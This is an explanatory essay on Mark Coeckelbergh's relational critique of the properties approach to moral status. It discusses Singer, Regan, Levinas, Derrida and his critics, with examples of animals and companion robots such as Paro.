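# Mark Coeckelbergh's Growing Moral Relations and his critique of moral status

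## The two works and their case against reasoning from properties

A being has moral status when it counts morally for its own sake, so that someone who mistreats it wrongs the being itself and not only its owner. Nearly everyone grants this status to other people and denies it to hammers. To decide harder cases, philosophers have mostly named a property that matters, such as the capacity to feel pain, and asked whether a fish or a robot has it. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, thinks this approach is mistaken from the start. He proposes to study the relations, language and ways of living through which beings come to count morally.

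Coeckelbergh made the case in a book and a paper, both from his time at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he was an assistant professor from 2007 to 2014. According to the University of Vienna's page *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Mark Coeckelbergh*, he has been professor of philosophy of media and technology there since December 2015.

Palgrave Macmillan published the book, *Growing Moral Relations*, in July 2012. Part I, "Moral Ontologies: From Individual to Relational Dogmas", examines existing theories of what moral status is and which beings have it. Part II is nearly twice as long, according to Jac Swart's review, *Mark Coeckelbergh* (2013). In it, Coeckelbergh asks what must already be in place in language, society, bodies, technology and religion before anyone can ascribe moral status to a being, meaning treat or describe it as having that status.

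The paper, *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), applies the book's approach to robots. It appeared online that October and in print the next year, in an issue of *Philosophy & Technology* on machine morality. Gunkel and Bryson asked in their *Introduction to the special issue on machine morality* whether machines could be moral agents, moral patients or both. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is a being that agents can wrong. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Coeckelbergh discusses agents too, but his argument is mostly about patients. He uses "moral status" and "moral standing" almost interchangeably.

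David Gunkel, one of the two editors, called the book "a real game changer" in his review, *Mark Coeckelbergh* (2013). He later wrote with Coeckelbergh, so his praise comes from an ally. Swart also admired the book but was not persuaded, and his objections are a more useful test of its argument.

### One form of argument, many properties

Coeckelbergh calls the usual procedure the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, restate it from page 14 of the book as a syllogism, which in slightly plainer words runs:

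1. Having property p is enough for moral status s.
2. Entity x has property p.
3. So entity x has moral status s.

The two best-known philosophical defences of animals both reason from properties. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that any being able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that this interest should count. Tom Regan, responding to the Kantian tradition, chose a different property. He held that people are all "subjects-of-a-life", meaning that they have wants, beliefs and feelings, and that their welfare matters to them. Many animals are subjects of a life as well. Singer and Regan start from rival moral theories, but as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel noted in *Facing Animals* (2014), both assume that one settles an animal's status by finding the right property and then checking whether the animal has it.

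John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), stresses that the template is flexible. Someone who thinks suffering is the wrong criterion can substitute the capacity for speech or for religious belief. An objection to one property therefore does not refute the form of argument, so Coeckelbergh needs objections to the form itself.

Swart's summary of the book adds a premise about a class of animals, which he illustrates with his dog Bobby. Sentience (the capacity to feel) implies a right to care, all mammals are sentient, and Bobby is a mammal, so Bobby has a right to care. This version is closer to how people reason in practice, since they usually infer that an animal is sentient from the kind of animal it is, rather than by examining its nervous system.

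Both versions treat the property as sufficient for moral status, so neither can show that a being lacks that status. Concluding that a robot has no moral rights because it is not conscious requires the further premise that only conscious entities have rights. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, does not state this premise. His example is the argument that all conscious entities have moral rights, and he says that people deny robots rights "on this basis". Many defenders of the properties approach, including Singer, do hold this premise, but it needs its own defence.

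### Doubts about the premises

In the 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh questions whether anyone can know which property counts, asking whether we have access to some "Book of Values" whose statements about moral status nobody can doubt. Gunkel writes in his review that rationality, speech, consciousness, sentience and suffering have all been rival candidates. In 2018 Coeckelbergh added that people have often been wrong about moral status, for instance when they gave no standing to slaves or to animals.

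Swart replies that utilitarian and Kantian theories exist to answer this question. One may reject their assumptions, but Swart complains that Coeckelbergh ignores their answers and simply treats them as inadequate. This complaint seems right. Singer, for example, argues that the capacity to suffer matters morally because a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it. Anyone who rejects his premise has to say what is wrong with that reason. The long disagreement over which property matters shows at most that some of the proposals were mistaken.

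Even if everyone agreed to base moral status on suffering, we would still have to find out which beings suffer, and nobody can directly observe another creature's inner states. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel give the example of a lobster that makes a sound when a cook boils it alive. They ask whether the sound is a sign of pain or a reflex, whether having a nervous system would settle the matter, and how complex that system would have to be. In 2025 they raised the same doubt about artificial intelligence, asking exactly why a particular system lacks sentience.

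Danaher points out that the difficulty is just as real for other human beings, whose minds we can't inspect either. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answer that there is far more ambiguity with animals, which is true but only a difference of degree. Swart regards the whole matter as a problem of application, which any theory has. A relational theory would face the problem of how to establish that a significant relationship with an entity exists. Ted Benton, in a review titled *Growing Moral Relations*, goes further and holds that we are morally required to find out what harms and comforts another being, by patient observation and sometimes by experiment.

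Coeckelbergh himself gave up part of this argument. The philosopher Steve Torrance had remarked that the doubt about other minds is Cartesian because it adopts Descartes's demand for absolute certainty, and so belongs to the tradition the book attacks. Coeckelbergh accepted the remark in the 2013 paper. He wrote that he had beaten the standard approach at its own game but could not stop there, and in the same section he asks why anyone should strive for absolute certainty at all. He proposes instead that people already know something about the beings they stand in relation to. But if he can do without certainty, so can Singer, and the remaining doubt is an ordinary dispute over evidence about lobsters.

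Swart also finds in the book a doubt about whether we can draw sharp boundaries between kinds. This doubt affects only the version of the argument with the class premise. "All mammals are sentient" is useful in Bobby's case because biologists know fairly well what a mammal is and because mammals are alike in the relevant way. "Robot" is a much less useful class because it includes both factory arms and talking companions. But a defender of properties can examine the individual machine instead, as the three-line syllogism already requires, so she loses only a convenient shortcut if the boundaries between kinds are blurred.

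### What the doubts would show

In the 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh concludes only that if both premises are open to doubt, we cannot know for sure that the entity has the moral status in question. This is a much weaker claim than that properties do not matter.

Suppose a cook is 80 per cent confident that the capacity to suffer confers moral status and 70 per cent confident that lobsters can suffer, and that the two judgements are independent. She should then be at least 56 per cent confident that lobsters have moral status (more, if some other property might also confer it). She is far from certain, but she still has a reason to think before she cooks the lobster. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite as a current example of the properties approach, Jeff Sebo allows for this sort of reasoning. On his account, a high probability of sentience can be enough for an AI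 system to count morally. Besides, doubt about whether the lobster feels pain is troubling only to someone who already thinks that pain matters.

Swart also defends reasoning from properties on its record. He writes that it helped to free slaves and protect animals, and that it may do the same for other beings. He notes that Coeckelbergh himself offers the rights approach of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outstanding example of such reasoning, and Swart counts that approach among the great political and ethical achievements of the last century. Coeckelbergh does not dispute this history. The 2013 paper describes the emancipation of slaves and women in the same terms, and *Facing Animals* credits Singer and the Kantians with putting concern for animals on the political agenda. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out in 2025 that people have also used rationality and consciousness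 to justify abusing those who supposedly lacked them. Both histories are real, and they suggest that an argument from properties is as good or bad as its premises. Evidence can correct a false premise about who can reason or suffer.

Swart would keep properties and add relations. He asks how anyone could explain the moral difference between keeping tamed lions and keeping dogs in a circus without mentioning the animals' biological constitution. He also points out that Coeckelbergh relies on properties on page 131 of the book, where he distinguishes animals from humans by their lack of a capacity for hope.

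The book does make an objection that even complete certainty would not answer. On page 17, which Swart quotes, Coeckelbergh objects that the approach considers entities "in isolation from other entities—including the observer", and compares the moral philosopher to a scientist who forces nature to give up her secrets. In 2018 he called this the deeper problem and described a moral dissection that reduces the animal or robot to its relevant properties and loses the encounter with it. Swart replies that people who learn only by engaging and experimenting may discover too late that they failed to protect something valuable, and that stepping back to reflect is one way to avoid this.

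### People who know that it is a machine

Coeckelbergh also complains that the properties approach does not help us understand how people behave towards robots, and this complaint too would stand however much we learned. People who own Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, or who spend their days with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care that it does not fall. Yet if asked what it is, they say it is a robot. On Coeckelbergh's account, someone who reasons from properties can respond to this gap between belief and behaviour only by asking, "Don't you know this is a machine?", which makes the behaviour seem childish or ignorant.

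Coeckelbergh is right that a theory of which beings have moral status does not explain why people cuddle Paro. It isn't meant to, and psychologists can study that question without challenging the theory. The theory also doesn't imply that these people are irrational. If Paro has no moral status, nobody owes it anything, but caring for it need not be a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to take good care of a grandmother's violin. Only someone who thinks the care is owed to the machine could be called irrational, and the people in Coeckelbergh's examples know they are dealing with a machine.

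With animals, the gap often runs in the other direction. *Facing Animals* opens with the observation that people kill and eat pigs, which can feel pain, while they treat dogs and cats as friends or children for reasons that have little to do with biology. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to understand how such practices come about before judging them. Singer would say that the practice is wrong and should change. Bluntly telling people that their behaviour is mistaken seemed unkind in the case of a Paro's owner, but here it is the whole point of the theory. A philosopher who objects to it has to say what he would tell people about killing and eating pigs.

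### Why virtue ethics does not satisfy him

An older way to avoid the search for properties is to look at the person who acts. When Boston Dynamics showed its employees kicking the robot dog Spot to prove that it could keep its balance, some viewers protested. Kant's remarks on animals suggest a possible justification for the protest. He held that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work for him breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the humane qualities in himself that he needs for his dealings with people. In virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it forms and expresses, Kant's point turns into a claim about vice, that someone who habitually mistreats robots becomes a worse person.

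In 2018 Coeckelbergh called the virtue argument probably the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots. One advantage is that it does not depend on showing that people who kick robots go on to kick people, because it holds that the damage to their character is bad in any case. The evidence for the comparable claim about violent video games is disputed.

Coeckelbergh is dissatisfied with the argument because it is entirely about humans. It gives the robot or the dog at best a weak, indirect standing, derived from the person who mistreats it. Benton quotes his objection, from page 32 of the book, that whether we treat a being rightly must be "at least partly related to something about that entity". The objection is good and can be taken further. Kicking Spot seems cruel to people but kicking a football does not, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning some difference between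 Spot and the football.

Benton agrees with the requirement but says Coeckelbergh's own approach is difficult to reconcile with it. If a dog's moral status comes from the language, habits and culture of the people around it, the explanation again seems to lie mostly with the people. Coeckelbergh could answer that a relation involves both parties, so a dog's relation to its owner is also something about the dog. For that answer to work, he would have to describe the relation without relying on the facts that make it possible, such as the dog knowing its owner's voice and yelping when someone steps on its paw.

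## Relations, and what makes ascribing moral status possible

If a dog counts morally because of its relations, we need an account of what those relations are. Coeckelbergh spends much of Part I looking for a philosophy that can provide one. He stops looking in Part II because he thinks even the best theory of relations would repeat the mistake he found in Singer and Regan.

### The search for a relational view

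Communitarians such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor offered Coeckelbergh an obvious starting point. They hold that people become who they are as members of a community, so society does more than serve individuals who existed before it. Coeckelbergh had considered this view in *Robot Rights?* (2010), which sketched a social-relational argument for giving some robots moral consideration. There he objected that the communitarians' communities include only humans. According to Benton, he adds in the book that communitarians still think in terms of separate things with properties. He finds collectivism unhelpful too, as Bernhard Irrgang's German review, *Mark Coeckelberg* (2015), reports, citing page 37. The 2010 paper suggests a reason. If a nation has an essence and its members are merely its organs, collectivism still relies on essential properties but assigns them to the nation instead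 of to individuals.

Deep ecologists, who reject human-centred ethics, do include animals and forests. Coeckelbergh takes from them the idea that one cannot define an animal without mentioning its place in an ecosystem. But he noted in 2010 that ecologists usually say little about society, and a farm pig's life depends far more on a feed supplier and a slaughterhouse than on any ecosystem.

Marxists study social relations, and Coeckelbergh most likes the account in Benton's *Natural Relations*. Benton reviewed Coeckelbergh's book, which builds on that work. He was grateful but said his own argument is less relational than Coeckelbergh takes it to be. He was also puzzled that Coeckelbergh distances himself from Marxism on page 148 after excusing Benton from its main failings. Benton guesses that Coeckelbergh differs from Marxists over the idea of transforming the world, since he prefers to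 speak of growth and adaptation.

The French thinker Bruno Latour rejects the division between nature and society. He writes of "collectives" in which humans and non-humans belong together, and such hybrids are prominent in *Growing Moral Relations* from page 58. A pet dog, for example, descends from wolves but owes its shape to breeders and its legal identity to a microchip. Latour might still not satisfy Coeckelbergh, because the word "collective" suggests members that existed before anyone assembled them.

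The search ends with the anthropologist Tim Ingold. On Swart's account, Ingold regards every entity as a node in a field of relationships, which we can understand only by looking at how it develops. An organism grows up within its relations rather than existing first and entering into them later. Coeckelbergh concludes that moral standing expresses relationships that are active and developing. On page 68 he stops asking which property counts and asks how humans should relate to other beings, given that they already share a world.

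### Relations before relata

On page 45, in a passage Gunkel quotes, Coeckelbergh says that relations are "prior" to their relata, the things that stand in them. He later quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott to the same effect. Most people would say the reverse, that if Anna owns Rex, both must exist before one can own the other.

Relations can be "prior" in several senses. They may come first in time, as when a child is born into a family that already keeps dogs and eats pigs. They may also come first by definition, since an animal is a pet only if someone keeps it and livestock only if someone farms it. Both claims are true, and the second matters for ethics because so much of an animal's treatment depends on whether people class it as a pet or as livestock. The claim that the dog itself is nothing more than its relations is much bolder.

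Benton thinks the bold claim is incoherent. Following Bertrand Russell's argument against the idealist F. H. Bradley, he holds that the concept of a relation makes sense only if there are particular things that are related. He says that things do change as their relations change, but that we can only say so if they remain the same things throughout. If a breeder sells a beagle to a laboratory and a family later adopts it, its relations have changed completely. But nobody can say that it went from test animal to pet without talking about the same beagle.

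Coeckelbergh had seen this problem in 2010. He considered two answers: that relata do not exist, or at least have no fixed reality, and that they exist but we can explain them only through something like evolutionary theory. Of the first, he added that "we can work and live with appearances". He left the question open, while keeping the common-sense idea that the world contains many kinds of entity. Benton's objection defeats the bold claim, but Coeckelbergh does not need that claim. He only needs the beagle's standing as a test animal or a pet to depend on its relations, which is compatible with the beagle existing.

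The rest of Benton's objection is harder to answer. He agrees that grasshoppers, dogs and chimpanzees count morally in different ways, depending on the relations people can have with them. But nobody can have the same relations with a grasshopper as with a dog, partly because of what grasshoppers and dogs are like.

### Why he does not want a theory of relations

In 2010 Coeckelbergh thought that a relational approach would ultimately need a relational ontology, a theory of what individuals and societies are. By 2012 he had changed his mind, writing in *Growing Moral Relations* that the approach is attractive only if nobody takes it for an alternative moral ontology, meaning a better description of moral reality (p. 6).

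He gives his reasons most clearly in the 2013 paper. Someone who says that the robot seal Paro has moral status because of its relations must find out which relations it has and which of them matter. She can be wrong about both, just as Singer can be wrong about lobsters. Her view also separates theory from experience again, since an owner who experiences Paro as a companion does not experience it as one of two relata. And describing an animal as a node in a network still replaces it with an abstraction, which Coeckelbergh regards as a kind of violation.

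Coeckelbergh deserves credit for applying his objections to his own view. But he may have given up more than he had to, because his doubts about knowledge were not strong enough to defeat Singer and are no stronger against his own view. Biologists can find out which wolves hunt together, and philosophers can then argue about whether that matters.

By doing so, he also loses an argument against Mary Anne Warren, who had proposed that moral status depends on several criteria, some relational and some not. Coeckelbergh objected in 2010 that one can't simply add relations to the list, because the two kinds of criteria come with conflicting views of what individuals and societies are. If his approach is no longer a view of what anything is, it is hard to see how they conflict. Warren's mixed list, which resembles what Swart wants, then becomes much harder to dismiss.

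Gunkel describes Coeckelbergh's own position as relational, phenomenological and transcendental. It is relational because, on this view, moral status arises between beings rather than inside one of them. Phenomenology is the study of how things appear in lived experience, and the position is phenomenological because Coeckelbergh asks how a being appears to people, leaving aside what it may be behind the appearance. "Transcendental" is Kant's term. He argued that people could not experience objects at all unless their minds already ordered what they perceive in space and time. A transcendental argument starts from something that plainly happens and works back to what must be in place for it to happen.

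Coeckelbergh starts from the fact that people treat some animals as friends and others as food. He argues that they could not do this without a language, a society, a body and much else. So on page 7 he asks under what conditions a being appears to have moral status, rather than what moral status is. According to Benton, Coeckelbergh does not present these conditions as the kind of causes a scientist would look for.

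### A pig and a dog

Coeckelbergh's abstract of the book lists six kinds of condition for ascribing moral status: linguistic, social-cultural, natural-bodily, material-technological, religious-spiritual and historical-spatial. He holds that these conditions both make our way of ascribing moral status possible and limit it, which would explain why people find it so hard to think differently about animals and machines.

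In 2010 Coeckelbergh recommended studying how people relate to pigs in meat production, and comparing this with how they relate to pets, before asking what kind of animal a pig is. This report extends the comparison to all six conditions, using a farm pig and a pet dog as an illustration. Most of the details are not Coeckelbergh's.

The linguistic part does come from Coeckelbergh. In a 2016 reply to the philosopher Michal Piekarski, he and Gunkel argue that people bring a dog closer by naming it, and that they turn a pig into raw material to exploit for food by denying it a name. This is persuasive, but it is not clear whether the name or the attitude comes first. A family that names its puppy has already decided to keep it, and a farmer who doesn't name his pigs has already decided to sell them. The name may only strengthen an existing attitude.

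Coeckelbergh borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "form of life" for the social and cultural conditions, meaning the shared practices and habits within which words and judgements make sense. On page 117, in a passage Swart quotes, he says that people grow into these by learning to use words and to do things, rather than by rational agreement. For example, a child learns to treat dogs as pets and pigs as food years before she could defend the distinction.

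Having a form of life also means having a body. People respond to an animal before deciding how to, partly from biological reaction and partly from habit, and they can't fully control this response (p. 126). For example, a dog leans against someone's leg and the person pats it. Few people who eat pork ever get close enough to a pig for anything similar to happen. The passages Swart quotes are about human bodies, however, and the dog's own abilities also help make ascribing moral status possible.

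Technology is one reason why so few people meet a pig. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel hold that technological practices are not neutral, because people who keep up a practice also keep thinking and talking in a certain way. Someone who looks after two thousand pigs with automatic feeders and ear tags can hardly treat each one as an individual, whatever he believes about pigs. On page 149 Coeckelbergh describes technology as intervening in processes of life and growth that are already under way. Farming fits this description well, since farmers steer how pigs breed and grow.

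The religious conditions are harder to apply. Coeckelbergh thinks that moral status originally had a religious dimension, which has since taken secular forms. He finds relational thinking closer to the natural religions of prehistoric societies, which in his view did not see the world as a hierarchy. To take a more familiar case, Jewish and Islamic law forbid eating pork but don't lead people to regard pigs as friends. A religion can therefore change how people treat an animal without changing its moral status.

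Among the historical and spatial conditions, Gunkel mentions patterns of domestication and alienation that belong to the colonial legacy of Western thought. On a smaller scale, dogs live in the house, while pigs live in sheds that most people only drive past. Many families in rural Europe used to keep a pig in the yard, feed it kitchen scraps and kill it before winter. They knew the pig well and ate it anyway, so living close to an animal is not enough to make it a friend.

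Coeckelbergh's six conditions could serve as a checklist for explaining why animals as similar as dogs and pigs lead such different lives. But not all six are transcendental conditions, meaning conditions without which nobody could ascribe moral status. Describing a pig as livestock requires some language, but it doesn't require automatic feeders, which people did without for thousands of years. To explain why the dog is a friend and the pig is not, Coeckelbergh has to cite particular words, sheds and customs, which could have been different.

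### Which form of life?

Benton makes a similar objection to the term "form of life". Sometimes it seems to mean a precondition in Kant's sense, which nobody can study because all study takes place within it. At other times it means how a particular society lives, which changes over time and is described by anthropologists. Benton suspects that this shift allows Coeckelbergh to write about "our" form of life as though everybody shared the same one. He also asks why we should not try to describe forms of life if they do vary.

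Coeckelbergh does not seem to have answered Benton directly. He comes closest in his and Gunkel's reply to Piekarski, who had accused them of taking an empirical approach. They answered that their approach was transcendental, but that they used the method in a "relative or relational way" and attended to concrete practices. In effect, they chose the changing social fact over the fixed condition. In 2025 they went further and called for empirical studies of how different people construct moral status, including sociological work on cultural variation and power.

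Benton's own account of human-animal relations is sociological, so he could hardly object to that. But the word "transcendental" now adds little. That leaves a history and sociology of how people come to value animals, and a useful reminder that historians and sociologists have a form of life too.

### Letting relations grow

Coeckelbergh argues that moral thinking can change only if these wider relations change. People will think differently about robots if they start to talk about them differently and include them in their social world, and if technology develops in a way that makes this easier. Philosophers can influence the process to some extent but can't command it. Who belongs to "us", he writes in 2013, "cannot and should not be forced but has to grow". Irrgang reports another reason for restraint from page 9, that ascriptions of moral status can change only within limits if morality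 is to keep its emotional dimension. Coeckelbergh's abstract calls the exercise "philosophical yoga", a way of becoming more aware of one's moral breathing.

Benton takes Coeckelbergh to mean that people can think new moral thoughts only when new moral relations have already emerged. This seems false, though Coeckelbergh is right that nobody comes to love pigs because of a logical argument. Singer wrote *Animal Liberation* while factory farming was spreading and most people's relations with pigs and hens were becoming more distant. Coeckelbergh could answer that Singer drew on what was already part of his form of life, such as affection for pets and the memory of campaigns against slavery. No doubt Singer did, but every new moral thought has some precedent, so on this reading the claim no longer rules anything out.

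The claim that moral boundaries *should* not be forced is more troubling, and Benton's complaint about urgency applies to it. People in the same society keep cats, confine chickens in intensive farms, hunt foxes for pleasure and feed wild birds through the winter. Benton points out that these practices produce contradictory moral experiences, and that trying to change each one poses a different kind of challenge. Words like "growth" and "adaptation" obscure the conflict between people with opposing aims, such as a poultry company and a campaigner for hens.

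The European Union's ban on barren battery cages, which took full effect in 2012, forced farmers to keep hens differently. It also changed the technology of egg production, and technology is one of Coeckelbergh's six conditions. By his own account, then, such a law is a promising way to change how people think about hens, so it is hard to see why he should object to forcing farmers to comply. He might say the law could pass only because attitudes had already grown. That is probably true, but campaigners had worked for years to make them grow. The 2013 paper acknowledges that concerns about animals are more urgent than concerns about robots, and that people are complicit in what happens to the animals they eat, but it makes no direct argument about what people should do.

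Swart is worried about the damage people may do while they are learning. Coeckelbergh wants to replace an ethics of distance with one of engagement, and on pages 163 and 164 he writes that people who want to know the good life have to experiment, because they lack experience, not theory. This is sensible advice for a new dog owner, who can correct mistakes, but bad advice for someone considering draining a marsh, because the marsh will already be gone if the experiment shows that it was valuable. Swart accepts that the precautionary principle has critics, but thinks it may still spare people such regrets.

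Coeckelbergh could reply that experienced people are often the most careful, and that a good farmer, for example, knows what not to try. This reply works where somebody has the relevant experience, but nobody has experienced the loss of this particular marsh. He does not seem to have answered Swart on this point either. In 2018 he asked for "less certainty and more caution and patience" in thinking about moral standing, but this was caution about reaching conclusions, whereas Swart wanted people to act cautiously before they had reached any.

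## Meeting robots and animals: appearance, knowledge and the return of properties

An elderly woman has grown very attached to her robot seal, Paro, and regards it as a pet or a baby. In the 2013 paper, Coeckelbergh argues that people should discuss her relation with the seal rather than whether it has moral standing. For example, others in her nursing home may encourage or condemn the attachment, and their attitude helps to shape it. One could also ask whether Paro comforts her and whether her daughter visits less often now that she has it.

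A nurse would find these questions more useful than a debate about the rights of robots. But they don't settle the original question of whether anyone owes the robot anything. When the woman dies, her relation with the seal ends, and the home has to decide what to do with it. Almost everyone would say the staff owe it nothing, and the obvious reason is that Paro feels nothing when they put it in a cupboard.

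### How a robot appears

That reason relies on a contrast between what Paro really is and how it appeared to its owner. Coeckelbergh rejects this contrast. He thinks a robot can appear in several ways, as a machine to the engineer and as a companion to the woman, and neither way of seeing it is correct in advance. He thinks some ways are better than others, but people have to work out which by looking at particular robots and situations, and abstract reasoning can only be part of that.

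He also holds that calling a robot a "machine" or "it" already takes a moral stance. Someone who senses that a human-looking robot is watching her, and at once corrects herself because it is only a machine, has cut the experience short before finding out what it meant. He makes a fair point about how words direct attention, but calling a robot a "companion" takes a stance too, and a company that sells robots has good reason to prefer that word. A word can also discourage a certain attitude and still be accurate, as "machine" is for Paro.

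Coeckelbergh also objects that the properties approach recognises only one legitimate moral subject, the person whom reason and science have convinced. He wants to hear from people who deal with robots in hospitals, homes and drone control rooms, and who face the practical problem of how to relate to a particular entity.

### Levinas's face and Derrida's cat

Coeckelbergh finds a model for this in Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. For Levinas, when I meet another person, her "face" (her presence as someone I have to answer to, not just her features) makes a demand on me before I have classified her. If a stranger collapses on the pavement, I don't establish that he has a mind before I help him. Most moral philosophers assume the opposite order, in which I first find out what is in front of me and then work out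 what I owe it.

Coeckelbergh changes Levinas's account in two ways. Levinas limited morality to relations between humans, whereas Coeckelbergh leaves open whether an animal or a robot can have a face, and thinks people can only find out by living with one. Levinas also concentrated on the relation between I and you, to which Coeckelbergh adds everything that surrounds it, including the language, technology and religion he had counted among the conditions for ascribing moral status.

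Coeckelbergh takes a second lesson from the philosopher Jacques Derrida's cat. Derrida wrote about standing naked in front of her and wondering whether she "responds" to him. He insisted that she was a real cat and did not stand for all the cats on earth. Donna Haraway, who writes about science and living with dogs, complained in *When Species Meet* (2008) that he then lost interest in her and went back to his nudity and his books. Haraway was willing to believe that he knew how to greet this cat and did so politely every morning, but she thought it a pity that none of this made it into his philosophy.

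Coeckelbergh concludes that philosophers know more about the creatures they live with than they publish. He asks for stories about encounters with a particular robot dog at least as much as for arguments about moral standing, and he wonders whether people will one day say that someone has "met her robot".

Derrida's cat, however, could greet him back. Haraway calls the morning greeting mutually responsive, and it worked because the cat recognised him and presumably wanted to be fed. We want to know whether anything similar can happen with a robot, but we can't settle that from the human partner's story.

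Coeckelbergh is cautious here. The word "companion" originally meant someone who shares your bread, and he concedes that machines can't do that and may have no real openness to the world. On whether relations with robots could ever be ethical in Levinas's full sense, he writes, "Personally, I doubt it". He makes no claim in the paper about the moral status of robots, and suggests only that there may be room for moral experiences between "mere machine" and a true other.

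### Facing animals

*Facing Animals* applies the same ideas to animals, where more is at stake. Levinas was unsure whether a snake could have a face, and Derrida objected that Levinas still saw animals as Descartes had, as machines without speech. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that Levinas's own account of the ethical relation does not rule animals out. They follow the philosopher Matthew Calarco, who reasons that if nobody knows where the face begins and ends, we must allow that anything might take on a face.

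They think it is a mistake to ask whether pigs have faces, because that would make having a face one more property to check for. They ask instead under what conditions a particular animal can take on a face. Language is part of their answer. English speakers raise pigs and eat pork, and the change of word may keep them from remembering where the meat came from. Names and places are also part of the answer, and they separate the farm pig from the pet dog too. They write that the face of a pig on an industrial farm does not appear unless someone names the pig or takes it off the farm.

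This is a good description of how people manage not to think about pigs, but it leaves open whether the shed hides the pig's claim on us or prevents the claim from existing. If the shed hides the claim, the pig had it before anybody faced the pig, and the natural explanation is the pig's capacity to suffer. If there is no claim until a face appears, a farm that keeps every face from appearing has wronged nobody. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel speak of "defacing" animals, which suggests that they think something is there to deface. Yet they say that their analysis does not in itself imply that anyone should treat farm animals more personally.

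Their closing example contains the same ambiguity. They report that the Indian government had declared dolphins to be "non-human persons" with rights to life and liberty. One could defend this by pointing to dolphins' intelligence and the name-like whistles they use to call each other. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel prefer to say that the ground for dolphins' rights is "gradually revealed and constructed" as people get to know them. "Constructed" is right about the legal status, which did not exist until a government declared it. "Revealed" is the better word for the whistles, which dolphins were already using before biologists had spent long enough with the animals to notice.

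### Does living with a robot tell us whether it can suffer?

Coeckelbergh calls his approach non-Cartesian partly because he rejects the sharp divide, which he traces to Descartes, between human beings, who have souls, and animals and machines, which do not. He thinks that Western culture has always defined humans by what they are not, formerly gods and beasts and now robots, and that it uses human-looking robots to maintain the distinction. Following Gunkel, he observes that the word "machine" has long been used to exclude others, as when Descartes described animals as machines.

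Coeckelbergh also gives up the demand for certainty, so he has to explain what people can know about other beings without it. Torrance had commented on this demand at a symposium in Birmingham in July 2012, the proceedings of which Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012) edited as *The Machine Question*. Coeckelbergh answers that people already know other beings because they already stand in relation to them. Most of this knowledge is tacit, a term he takes from Michael Polanyi for what people know without putting it into words. He concludes that the question "What do you know about that entity?" is obsolete, because a relation has already bridged the gap that the question depends on.

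People certainly have such knowledge. A woman who has kept a dog for ten years can tell from the way it gets up that its hip hurts, perhaps without being able to say what she noticed, and a vet can confirm it. Her knowledge is reliable because the pain changes how the dog moves, and she has learned over the years to see the change.

Paro's owner also has tacit knowledge. She knows how to hold the seal and what will make it move or cry. But she would know this whether or not Paro felt anything, so her skill is not evidence of whether it does. Coeckelbergh suggests talking to the people who design robots as well as those who use them, and here the designers would be more help because they can explain what produces the cry. However, their explanation is explicit knowledge about how the machine works, and he says the properties approach relies too heavily on that sort of knowledge.

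People can also learn the wrong things from close relations. Slaveholders lived alongside the people they enslaved, often in the same house, and many were sure they knew them well. Coeckelbergh might answer that such a relation was already corrupt, and that he never said relations were infallible. That is a reasonable reply, but we then need some way to tell when we have been misled by a relation, and it would have to take into account what the enslaved people thought and felt.

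Coeckelbergh's more radical answer is to replace the question "Does it suffer?" with "Is this robot part of 'us'?" Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, defends the opposite view, which he calls realist. He ties a being's moral status closely to its ability to experience satisfaction or suffering, and takes both to be objective facts about it. Even a reader who doesn't accept all of this could think that Coeckelbergh sets suffering aside too quickly, since whether it feels pain matters much more to a lobster in boiling water than whether it is part of "us".

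### Properties again

Several critics have argued that Coeckelbergh's approach still relies on properties. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) calls the relational approach a camouflaged version of the properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on its properties. He points out that designers now give robots properties that encourage people to bond with them.

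Paro is one of his examples too. Suppose he builds a rapport with one Paro. If actual relations create duties, he has duties to that seal but none to the identical one on the next shelf. If the potential for a relation is enough, every Paro counts, but that potential is itself a property. The first option seems arbitrary if he owes the duties to the seal for its own sake, but not if he really owes them to its owner.

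Sætra also objects that these relations run only one way. They don't depend on what goes on in the robot, so a child's security blanket or the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in the film *Cast Away* might also qualify for moral standing. In *Facing Animals*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had accused Singer and Regan of making humans the standard by valuing animals for experiences that resemble ours. Sætra replies that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's own approach is at least as human-centred, because it makes standing depend on how humans perceive and treat a thing. His argument seems stronger to me, since Singer at least asks how things are for the animal.

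Two other versions of the objection appear in Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 reply. Abootaleb Safdari, in *An Outline of Enactive Relationalism in the Philosophy of Robotics* (2025), calls Coeckelbergh's relationalism superficial because it risks slipping back into the approach it set out to avoid. Sven Nyholm, in *Humans and Robots* (2020), grants that people probably don't start with neutral facts about others and reason their way to moral conclusions. But he thinks properties still matter, and that mental properties in particular help determine how we ought to treat someone.

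Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, objects that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's position is a modest "as-if properties approach", which replaces having human properties with appearing to have them and so still starts from humans. Sætra thinks that properties are unavoidable, whereas Puzio wants to rethink them. She argues that consciousness or intelligence depends on a body, a context and a way of acting, and that our own properties are bound up with animals and technology from the outset. This would make room for a robot's particular way of being, but we would still not know which ways of being can go badly for the one who has them.

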